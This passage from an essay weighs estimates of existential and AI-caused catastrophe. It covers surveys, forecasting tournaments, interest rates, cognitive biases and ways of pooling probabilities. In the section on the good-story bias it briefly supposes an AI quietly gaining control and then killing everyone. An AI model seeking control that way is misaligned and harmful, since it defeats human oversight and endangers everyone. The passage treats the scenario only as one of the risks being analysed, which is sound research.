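AI had therefore gone from a gold medal in a contest for teenagers to a Millennium Prize problem in fourteen months. Suppose that one member of the panel had given this a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2026, and another 50 per cent. The outcome favours the second person's view of AI progress by 5 to 1. This is a reason to give the right-hand column of the table more weight than the panel's members would have when they answered, though the rapid scenario may still not come true, since it also requires machines to match people at physical work by 2030.

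It is much less informative about whether rapid progress would be dangerous. In the panel's written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent.

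### Who answers the surveys

Other surveys give higher numbers, partly because their respondents differ. In February 2026, 59 of the people invited to a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave their probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent. Half the answers lay between 14 and 50 per cent, and the full range was 5 to 95 per cent.

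The respondents have thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but they work on it because they already believed the risk was high. One critic pointed out that the organisers had also invited people who broadly shared an outlook. Selecting respondents this way would produce a high average estimate even if the risk were low. The organisers had also circulated essays by prominent members of the community before some respondents answered. The question covers more than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this need not make the future bad.

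AI researchers in general are a less select group. The newest large survey of them, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected answers in the autumn of 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Concern is therefore not confined to people who work on AI risk professionally. But knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting how societies will use it, and researchers who worry about the future of AI may be more likely to respond to a survey about it.

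A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Its author thinks this lack of knowledge affects how they judge the risk. It could equally be that worry leads people to read about safety. Only a study that taught the arguments to people chosen at random could distinguish between these explanations. The closest thing so far, the eight weeks of debate in 2023, did not change the sceptics' views.

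Forecasts depend as much on the threshold for a catastrophe as on who makes them. A University of Queensland (2026) study of 272 AI experts defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses of over 100 billion dollars, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. A few large cyberattacks could meet the financial criterion. The experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. These estimates are far higher than the LEAP forecast of 1 per cent by 2030.

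Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts and build up a track record. In the summer of 2022, its estimate for a question similar to the tournament's on global catastrophe was 30 per cent, while the superforecasters' estimate was 9 per cent. A year later, the Metaculus estimate had risen to 38 per cent, and the site's estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI had risen from 6 to 15 per cent. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus gives higher estimates than the superforecasters because it is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

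Metaculus has a good record on ordinary questions, and a commenter on the tournament's results noted that several of the most consistently successful forecasters and groups give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster does. These are only a handful of cases, and the commenter admits he noticed them partly because they fit his own views, but they do count against the idea that skilled forecasters as a class are unworried. Like everyone else, however, Metaculus users will probably never find out how well they did on a question about 2100.

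### What interest rates imply

Financial markets might avoid these problems, since investors lose money when they are wrong and are not selected for their opinions. A direct bet on extinction is useless, because the winner could never collect. But the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that an existing price, the real interest rate (the return on a loan after inflation), should respond to the expectation of doom. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.

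They argue that someone who expects to die soon has little reason to save and good reason to borrow and spend. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade also has little reason to save, since an extra thousand dollars will matter much less then than it does now. If many people expected AI soon either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich, they would therefore save less and borrow more, and interest rates would rise.

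A standard equation in economics expresses this as

r = ρ + δ + θg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer the present simply because they are impatient, δ is the yearly probability of extinction, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. To take some illustrative numbers, let ρ be 1 per cent and θ be 1. With 2 per cent growth and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If people expected growth of 30 per cent a year, it would be 31 per cent. If they expected ordinary growth and a 10 per cent chance of extinction every year, it would be 13 per cent.

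Thirty-year loans to the United States government paid a real rate below 2 per cent when Chow and colleagues were writing. They concluded that market prices did not reflect a high probability of either kind of transformation in the next few decades. Either the people predicting such a transformation were wrong, or investors could make a great deal of money by betting that interest rates would rise.

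The argument from low interest rates is much stronger against explosive growth than against the risks most forecasters estimate. The experts' median in the tournament, a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.08 per cent a year, and would add about 0.08 percentage points to the interest rate. The superforecasters' 1 per cent would add about 0.01 points, and even a 25 per cent chance by 2100 would add only 0.4 points. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks move long-term rates by more than that, so nobody could detect the effect. A 20 per cent chance of extinction within ten years would add about 2.2 points for that decade, so low rates are some evidence that investors do not expect a danger that large and that near.

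One objection is that the investors who set market prices may never have considered extinction. An investor who is certain it will happen in 2050 can profit only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. If they don't, she pays to hold an unpopular position for decades and dies without profiting from it. Because investors gain so little from being right, market prices may contain very little information about extinction.

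People who expect transformative AI might also save more. Someone who thinks machines will soon make her labour worthless has a strong reason to buy shares and land now, because only owners of capital will then have an income. The gains from growth might also go to a few people, or come as new goods worth saving for, such as life-extending treatments. Each of these would lower interest rates and could hide an expectation of explosive growth.

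## Biases in judging the risk of catastrophe

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk of extinction, and nothing that happens before 2100 will settle who was right, so each side tends to argue that the other's judgement is distorted. Psychologists have found many systematic errors in how people judge risk, usually by testing students on questions with known answers. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) applies this research to human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky is best known for warning that AI may kill everyone, so he is not neutral.

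### Why people might underestimate the risk

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events, such as owning a home or having a heart attack, with those of their classmates. On average they thought themselves about 15 per cent more likely than the others to experience the good events and 20 per cent less likely to experience the bad ones. Other researchers have often found the same pattern. Bostrom mentions surveys in which about three-quarters of motorists thought they were safer than the typical driver and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field.

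Not all of this has to be bias. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2011 that accurate people can give the same answers when the bad event is rare. If 5 students in 100 are going to get a disease and everyone knows which 5, the average chance is 5 per cent, and the other 95 are right to say that theirs is below average. (This doesn't rescue the sociologists.)

Unrealistic optimism, as Weinstein measured it, also doesn't apply well to extinction. The students in his study compared their own chances with other people's, but extinction would kill everyone. Optimism would lead people to underestimate existential risk only if they were optimistic about humanity as a whole, which his study didn't measure.

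The difficulty of imagining what has never happened may also bias judgments of catastrophic risk. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words that start with R, like "rope", are easier to think of than words like "park". The result has not held up well. When Peter Sedlmeier and colleagues tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's estimates roughly followed the real frequencies.

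Studies of actual dangers provide better evidence. In a 1978 study that Yudkowsky describes, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors correlated strongly with how often two newspapers reported each cause of death. Research on flood plains found that residents treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as about the worst that could happen. By preventing small floods, dams can make people feel safe enough to build on the plain, and the rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly losses go up.

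Yudkowsky infers that people probably underestimate the risk of extinction, since nobody has ever experienced it. That is plausible, but the 1978 study also found that people greatly overestimate rare causes of death. Extinction is also no longer hard to call to mind. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a researcher resigning from Anthropic accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views.

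If the good-story bias that Bostrom describes exists, we overrate scenarios that come to mind because they make good films, such as human heroes fighting off an invasion of monsters or robot warriors, and underrate dull ones. Correcting for this bias would mainly shift probability from exciting disasters to boring ones, and would only "possibly", in Bostrom's word, raise the total risk.

He offers the idea as a supposition and cites no experiment on it. Yudkowsky supports a similar idea with research on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked subjects whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 15, and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65.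 Paying people for accuracy made no difference. Yudkowsky argues that if an irrelevant number can shift estimates this way, a whole film should have a larger effect, and he complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. But a film doesn't supply a number, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for his claim about films.

The good-story bias also has unclear implications for AI risk, which makes up most of Ord's total. Correcting for the bias should lower the estimated probability of a war against robots, which is a classic film plot, and raise that of an AI quietly gaining control and then killing everyone in an afternoon, which would make a poor one. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023) reports that Americans' worries about extinction include alien invasion and asteroids, both of which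 it describes as very unlikely. Both are popular subjects for films, which fits Bostrom's idea, though in these cases the bias is making people worry too much.

### Why people might overestimate the risk

A detailed story can seem more probable than a vague one, although every added detail is one more thing that has to be true. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 88 undergraduates as an outspoken and very bright woman who, as a student, had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students ranked eight statements about her by probability, and 89 per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement cannot be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

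Tversky and Kahneman found the same error in a second experiment, where it couldn't have come from reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". They offered 125 students 25 dollars if a sequence of their choice came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence is the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does, but 65 per cent chose the longer one, apparently because it contains more green. Many researchers have since reproduced the Linda result, but the error becomes much less common when the question is how many people out of a hundred would fit each description.

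Professional forecasters also make the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a conference in the early 1980s, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimates were significantly higher.

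Because of the conjunction fallacy, readers should be suspicious when they find a specific story about the end of the world convincing. The fallacy applies equally to stories about why we are safe. Yudkowsky's example is a reassurance that nanotechnology is harmless because a United Nations commission will develop it first, prevent its spread until a worldwide defence exists, and keep that defence working indefinitely. The reassurance fails if any one of those steps fails.

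People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 52 per cent. Extinction could happen in many ways, so the same research that casts doubt on each separate scenario also suggests that people may underestimate the total risk.

Self-selection biases who answers the question, so it can mislead us even if every individual reasons well. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 1,000 people study the arguments about existential risk, and 900 conclude that the risk is 1 per cent while 100 conclude that it is 20 per cent. If 9 of the 900 and 40 of the 100 go on to specialise in the subject, a survey of specialists would give a median of 20 per cent, although the median among everyone who studied the arguments was 1 per cent.

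No experiment has measured how large this selection effect is. Academics rarely volunteer to debate the end of the world with strangers, so the experts who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament may have been unusually open to strange ideas. A commenter on the institute's announcement of the tournament proposes testing this by giving all participants a personality test and recruiting a third group of equally busy academics from unrelated fields. If that group also gave high estimates, the kind of person who volunteers would be a more likely explanation for the experts' worry than their knowledge of the hazards.

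Even a measured effect would not show which group was right. In the invented example, the 100 worried people might be the ones who understood the arguments.

### How a list changes the answer

Many estimates of existential risk come from a list of hazards, and the way someone divides up a list affects the total. Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, explains why. It holds that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of evidence, called its support, and the judged probability of A as against its alternative B is

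P(A rather than B) = s(A)/(s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. A more detailed description usually reminds people of evidence they would otherwise have overlooked. "Cancer, heart disease or some other natural cause" therefore has more support than "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing.

Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students about the causes of death of Americans. Some students judged a broad category, and others judged its parts separately:

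| Category | Judged as a whole | Sum of the parts | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes | 58% | 73% | About 92% |
| Unnatural causes | 32% | 53% | About 8% |

Splitting the category raised both estimates, which made the one for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes much less accurate. Later studies have mostly confirmed that splitting raises the total, but Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that it can lower the total if the listed examples are unusual.

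Ord's eight estimates sum to 19 per cent. If listing hazards separately inflates the sum by a factor of 73/58, as it did for natural causes, someone with the same beliefs who considered existential catastrophe as a whole would say about 15 per cent. With the factor for unnatural causes, 53/32, they would say about 11 per cent. But the students' results give no reason to prefer 11 or 15 per cent to 19, because a person who considers the risk as a whole may be forgetting some hazards.

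By contrast, people tend to underestimate hazards missing from the list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with a last branch for "all other problems". People who saw the full diagram gave that branch 7.8 per cent. Another group saw the diagram without three of its main branches. The last branch now covered those problems too and should have received 46.8 per cent, but this group gave it only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error. An entry such as Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen hazards may therefore be too small, for the same reason that the named entries may be too large.

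### Percentages and odds

The most striking result about judgements of extinction comes from the organisers of the 2022 tournament. They recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for the same probabilities as the experts and superforecasters. Later they went back to the same people, gave them a list of eight or ten events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Ezra Karger describes the results in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris:

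| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million |

The first answer is 750,000 times the second for extinction from any cause and 600,000 times the second for extinction caused by AI, a far larger difference than any argument about technology in this field makes to estimates.

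*Public opinion about existential risk*, a separate survey of 395 Americans, found similar percentages, with median estimates of 1 per cent for extinction within 50 years, 5 per cent within 100 years and 20 per cent within 500. These estimates are fairly consistent with each other, since a constant risk of 5 per cent a century compounds to 23 per cent over five centuries. But respondents might also have chosen these round numbers just to express that the risk is small over 50 years, a bit bigger over 100 and quite big over 500.

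People who answer 1 per cent may mean only that the risk is small. It is the lowest whole percentage above zero, and most of the percentages people meet in daily life, such as a candidate's chance of winning an election, are far higher. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely has no obvious lower number to give. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans about the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1 per cent, although the median was around 15 per cent. Larger numbers can be just as imprecise. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI. Asked whether she put the chance of extinction at zero, she said no, "Maybe like 15%."

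Estimates given as odds may be no better. The organisers changed both the format and the examples, so the examples could have acted as anchors. In a follow-up they removed the least likely examples, and several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have had no real estimate, or they may have meant "as unlikely as anything you can name". A commenter on the tournament's announcement suggests separating the two effects by showing some people the same rare events as percentages, and others odds with only common events as examples.

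The estimate of 1 in 15 million also seems too low. According to 80,000 Hours, Ord puts the chance of extinction from an asteroid at about 1 in a million, and the chance of extinction from any cause can't be lower than the chance from asteroids alone. An estimate that small would also need to rest on reasons with almost no chance of being mistaken, as Ord and colleagues argued about particle colliders.

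Nobody has repeated the experiment with the tournament's experts or superforecasters. A Forecasting Research Institute staff member, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because the experts already had views on the subject and the superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Some evidence supports this. In an article from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman report that restricting forecasters to a few broad categories makes their forecasts less accurate, especially for very rare events such as mass atrocities. Skilled forecasters' small probabilities are therefore informative. But mass atrocities are common compared with extinction, and a smaller effect could still be very large. If the change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of only 100, it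 would fall from 1 per cent to 1 in 10,000.

The way forward is to test question formats on rare events whose frequency is known. In the 2024 interview, Karger asks Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guesses less than one in a million. After he tells her the figure for lightning, she revises her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. By then, Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov had run early trials on a few hundred people, and some formats had produced more accurate answers than others. Karger did not yet know whether this result would replicate. It is also unknown whether a format that works for bee stings works for extinction, for which there are no death records.

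### From a bias to a correction

Suppose that a bias multiplies the odds people give by some factor k. To correct for it, divide by k:

corrected odds = stated odds/k

A stated probability of 5 per cent corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. If people double the odds of disasters like this one, k is 2 and the corrected probability is 2.6 per cent. If they halve the odds, k is 1/2 and the corrected probability is 9.5 per cent. Someone who knows only that people are biased can't choose between these figures. Even someone who knows that people overestimate the odds, but not by how much, can't tell whether to lower 5 per cent to 4 per cent or to 0.004 per cent.

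Nobody knows k for existential risk. Bostrom calls the evidence ambiguous even for ordinary dangers. Most people think they are less likely than others to fall victim to common risks, but one study he cites found that people overestimate many everyday risks to their own health. Another found that people's estimates are roughly what rational people with limited memories would give.

There are also good reasons for Bostrom's caution about applying findings on personal risks to existential ones. People have some experience of illness and car accidents, but none of extinction. Yudkowsky suggests that existential disasters trigger "a different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child remark that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. If so, results from ordinary questions are a poor guide to how people judge existential risks. That would weaken much of his own chapter,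 which relies on experiments about floods, dice and bank tellers.

The odds experiment comes closest to showing how much to correct estimates of extinction risk, because participants were asked about extinction itself and the effect was enormous. But it measured only how much two answers differed, so it can't show how far either was from the truth.

Since neither the direction nor the size of the overall bias is known, each side can find a bias that suits it. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that when people read that a technology was more beneficial, they also judged it less risky, although the information said nothing about risk. A researcher worried about AI can use this to explain why enthusiasts feel safe. An enthusiast can reply that the effect also runs the other way, so people who have read a lot about the dangers will underrate the benefits, including protection against other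 hazards. Yudkowsky admits that he once expected more from AI than from any other technology and felt no anxiety about it. He now thinks he was judging it by his general good feeling, but critics could say that his later fear comes from a general bad feeling.

Another argument of this kind relies on the tournament's finding that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the fifth of superforecasters who predicted best put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper suggests that the best predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would favour the lower estimates. But people with unusual opinions tend to score badly on this test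 even if they are right, and the worst-scoring experts' estimate of 32 per cent was far above the median for all experts.

Knowing about biases can make people worse at weighing evidence. Yudkowsky describes experiments in which Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with, a balanced set of arguments pushed them further apart, and those who knew most about politics were the most biased. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock cast doubt on the second finding with three large experiments, published in 2018, which found no sign that evidence against people's views drives them further the other way. But people are still tempted to look for faults only in unwelcome arguments, and knowing a long list of biases makes those faults easier to find.

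A charge of bias matters more when the quality of someone's judgement is most of the evidence for an estimate, as with Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. It matters much less for Carlsmith's argument, because his premises are true or false whatever his motives for believing them.

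## Combining the evidence into one probability

Someone who has a direct estimate of the risk, and several indirect reasons to change it, can combine them with Bayes's rule. Suppose a reader has studied the separate hazards and puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 5 per cent. She then takes three steps:

1. Write the direct estimate as odds, here 1 to 19, and list the evidence behind it.
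2. For each piece of evidence not on the list, estimate how many times more probable it is if a catastrophe is coming this century than if not.
3. Multiply the odds by each of these likelihood ratios, and turn the result back into a probability.

If the first new piece of evidence is twice as probable given a coming catastrophe as without one, the odds of catastrophe become 2 to 19, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. If a second piece is only a third as probable, the odds fall to 2 to 57, or about 3.4 per cent, and taking the two pieces in the reverse order gives the same result.

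Getting from 5 per cent to Bostrom's 25 means moving the odds from 1:19 to 1:3, which takes a combined ratio of about 6. Starting from 1 per cent, it takes 33. Here are rough ratios for the main indirect arguments:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | What 5 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Human survival since 1945 | 0.92 to 1 | 4.6% to 5% |
| The absence of visible aliens | 1 to 1.9 | 5% to 9% |
| Our birth rank, under the self-indication assumption | 1 | 5% |
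| Our birth rank, under self-sampling with a broad reference class | About 10 | About 34% |
| The simulation argument | No usable figure for this century | – |
| Psychological biases | Unknown, and possibly below 1 | – |

The empty sky has a likelihood ratio of 1.9 only as evidence that nearly every civilisation destroys itself sooner or later, so it should have less effect on an estimate for this century. Three independent arguments of that strength would be enough to raise a probability of 5 per cent to 25 per cent, but there aren't three. Only the doomsday argument is strong enough to do this on its own, if one accepts its premises. Raising 1 per cent to 25 per cent would take a likelihood ratio of 33, and nothing in the table comes close to that. A reader who starts at 1 per cent and accepts the doomsday argument in this form ends up at about 9 per cent.

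The arithmetic is easy, and most of the mistakes happen before it starts.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The second step works only for evidence that the direct estimate has not already used. Suppose a reader's estimate is 1.7 per cent, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it to 5 per cent. If she later forgets that she has used this evidence and applies the same ratio again, she gets 13.6 per cent.

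It is easy to count the same evidence twice when it reappears in another form. An analyst who based the yearly chance of nuclear war partly on the decades without one can't then lower the estimate because there has been no nuclear war. Ord's estimate for unforeseen hazards rests on general facts about technology, so a reader who raises his total because new technologies are unpredictable has counted that unpredictability twice. The problem is worst with expert surveys. Participants in the 2022 tournament cited Ord's book to one another, so someone who starts at Ord's one in six and raises it because the experts are also worried is partly counting Ord's own reasoning again.

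Listing the evidence behind the starting figure prevents most of this. Carlsmith's argument nearly provides such a list, because each premise has its own reasons. It may be impossible to reconstruct a list for a number that somebody reached by general reflection.

### Arguments that are not independent

*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example of how much independence matters. Two experts each give a claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, then collect separate evidence and lower their estimates to 25 per cent. Each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of one third, so the combined ratio is one ninth and the right answer is 10 per cent, lower than either expert's estimate. If both had started at 10 per cent and gone up to 25, the right answer would have been 50 per cent. But if both had read the same study, the right answer would be 25 per cent in either case.

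Suppose two research groups each start with a 1 per cent probability of existential catastrophe this century, and both revise it to 5 per cent. If their evidence is independent, the combined estimate is about 22 per cent. If they used the same evidence, because they read the same books and talk to the same people, it is still 5 per cent. Nobody can tell from the two estimates alone which case applies, but in a small field shared evidence is the better guess.

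Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, similarly argue that averaging survey responses works when each person has some independent information about the truth, so that their errors cancel. Researchers often run these surveys at conferences, where respondents can influence one another and come to share errors that averaging won't remove, however many people answer. An anonymous online form doesn't help much if the respondents all belong to a close-knit community.

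The strongest versions of different indirect arguments can also rest on incompatible assumptions. The doomsday argument has a large effect only if the reader rejects the self-indication assumption, while the Great Filter argument is most worrying if the reader accepts it. The reader therefore can't consistently multiply the highest likelihood ratio for each.

### When the method may be wrong

The simplest doomsday calculation, with only two possible population totals, turned 5 per cent into 98. Suppose the reader thinks this method is probably a mistake, but gives it a 10 per cent chance of being right. If we ignore the fact that the 98 per cent has no deadline, her overall estimate should be

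(0.10 × 0.98) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.143

or about 14 per cent. More than two-thirds of that comes from a method she thinks is probably wrong. Her opinion of the method now matters as much as everything she knows about the hazards, since adding one percentage point to her credence in it raises the total by about as much as adding one point to her direct estimate.

The case for accepting this result is that it follows from the rules of probability. Ord and colleagues use the same formula to correct for flawed arguments. If she gives the method a 10 per cent chance, her total can't be lower than 9.8 per cent, whatever she thinks about pathogens and AI. Someone who applies the correction to a reassuring report about a particle collider can't refuse to apply it here just because the answer is strange.

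The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes a related argument about the long-term future. He argues that even a 1 per cent credence in a model with extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, however many other models disagree. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that people assume the 1 per cent without arguing for it. Anyone can invent hypotheses with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Because so many specific claims about the distant future contradict each other, most of them must have very low probabilities, and a figure like 1 per cent needs an argument.

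Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, with illustrative numbers, and that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the hypothesis they were arguing about. So neither disputes the formula. They disagree about how much credence a weakly supported claim deserves, and the same question applies to the doomsday argument. That argument has serious defenders, so it deserves more credence than the carols. But a reader who thinks it absurd for Adam to expect a wounded deer may well give it much less than 10 per cent. At 1 per cent, the mixture comes to 5.9 per cent.

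An extreme result can also be evidence against the method that produced it. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* quotes a creationist calculation that put the odds against a living cell arising by chance at 10^4,478,296 to 1. The arithmetic may have been correct, but the chance that the calculation was irrelevant to how life began was vastly greater than the chance it reported. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay from the charity evaluator GiveWell, notes that if one component of a forecasting system disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion, the likely explanation would be a coding error. As an invented example, suppose the reader gave the doomsday method a 10 per cent chance of being sound before she saw its output, and thinks an unsound method is five times as likely as a sound one to produce a result as extreme as 98 per cent. Her credence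 in the method should then fall to about 2 per cent, and the mixture to 7 per cent.

GiveWell goes further and recommends "sandboxing" uncertain arguments, limiting how much any of them can affect a decision, however extreme its conclusion. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising. This is a sensible protection against a single bad number, but GiveWell defends it as a way to make better decisions and says explicitly that it isn't a way to reach correct beliefs, so the reader can't use it to set her probability. To reduce the doomsday argument's influence on that probability, she has to trust the argument less.

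The formula also raises a low estimate more easily than it lowers one. A doubtful method that gives 98 per cent nearly triples an estimate of 5 per cent, while an equally doubtful method that gives 0.01 per cent lowers it only to 4.5 per cent. A reader who keeps finding new, doubtful methods will therefore mostly revise her estimate upwards. That is legitimate if she finds them at random, but people who write about existential catastrophe tend to report the alarming ones.

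The doomsday argument's figure of 98 per cent also depends on leaving out middling futures. With those included, the method gave about 34 per cent, and giving it 10 per cent credence results in a combined probability of about 8 per cent.

### Averaging estimates that disagree

Forecasts don't fit easily into the three steps. Turning an expert's estimate into a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often such experts give that figure for disasters that happen and for disasters that don't, and nobody has such a record for extinction. Treating forecasts as rival estimates and pooling them is simpler.

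Take estimates of 1 and 25 per cent. The simple average is

(1% + 25%)/2 = 13%

The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root:

√(1/99 × 1/3) ≈ 1/17.2

or about 5.5 per cent. The choice of formula more than doubles the answer.

The simple average is right when exactly one of the estimates is sound and nobody knows which. It is then the mixture above with equal weights. The advantage of the geometric mean is that it fits well with Bayes's rule. Suppose that both forecasters learn something that doubles their odds, so that 1 per cent becomes 2 and 25 becomes 40. Pooling their new odds gives 10.4 per cent, and so does pooling their old odds and then doubling the result. With the simple average, the answer depends on the order, since updating first gives 21 per cent and pooling first gives 23.

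*Average probabilities, not log odds* shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 per cent. Three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50 per cent to a different outcome and 25 per cent to each of the other two. The geometric mean gives each outcome 32.5 per cent, for a total of 97.5. Rescaling the figures would correct the total, but the probability of extinction by AI would then depend on whether anyone had also asked the experts about pandemics.

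The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny numbers. Members of the public put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent when asked in one format and 1 in 15 million when asked in another. The simple average of those two figures is 2.5 per cent, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 17,000. This sensitivity is useful if the tiny number comes from someone with excellent evidence, which the simple average would nearly ignore. It is a fault if the person just meant "very unlikely", because a number not meant literally would then dominate the result.

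Commenters on the same post illustrate this with two questions. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The simple average is about 1 in 100, which is far too high. In the second, ten people estimate the chance that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The estimates are identical in both cases, but the tenth person is badly wrong about the lottery and is the only one worth listening to about the virus, so no formula that uses the numbers alone can be right in both.

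According to one commenter, the geometric method and the median both consistently beat the simple average on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. This is good evidence about ordinary forecasting but weaker evidence about extinction, where the estimates differ by much larger factors and nobody can check the answers.

How the estimates are averaged makes a large difference in the disagreement about AI. After eight weeks of discussion in 2023, the sceptics' median estimate was 0.12 per cent and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. The simple average is about 10 per cent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7 per cent. Each side understood the other's arguments but still started from different comparisons. The two groups therefore seem to have different models, one of which may be roughly right, rather than partial views of the same facts, so the simple average is the better choice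 here. The weights don't have to be equal, and a reader who trusts the sceptics three times as much as the concerned group gets about 5 per cent.

One could instead weight experts by their past accuracy. Beard and colleagues discuss a well-tested way to do this, using questions with known answers, but point out that it can't test anyone's ability to forecast extinction. They also warn about combining medians. Suppose (with invented numbers) that three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10, 50 and 90 per cent, and the chance that it would then cause extinction, in the same order, at 90, 10 and 50 per cent. Multiplying the two medians, both 50 per cent, gives 25 per cent. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9, 5 and 45 per cent, with a median of 9.

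### When a range is better than a number

A single probability doesn't show how firmly a person holds it. Someone may give a 50 per cent chance that a coin will land heads, and also a 50 per cent chance that a charity will fail for some reason she hasn't thought of. Learning more about coins won't change her first estimate, but an hour with the charity's accounts might change the second a lot. GiveWell calls this difference robustness.

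How much precision is useful depends on the purpose of the estimate. Rowe and Beard (2018) distinguish three purposes in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*. An insurer, or anyone comparing costs and benefits, needs a specific number. Someone choosing which hazard to work on first may only need to know which is more probable. People who want to act together can do so once they agree on an upper or lower bound, even without agreeing on a more exact figure.

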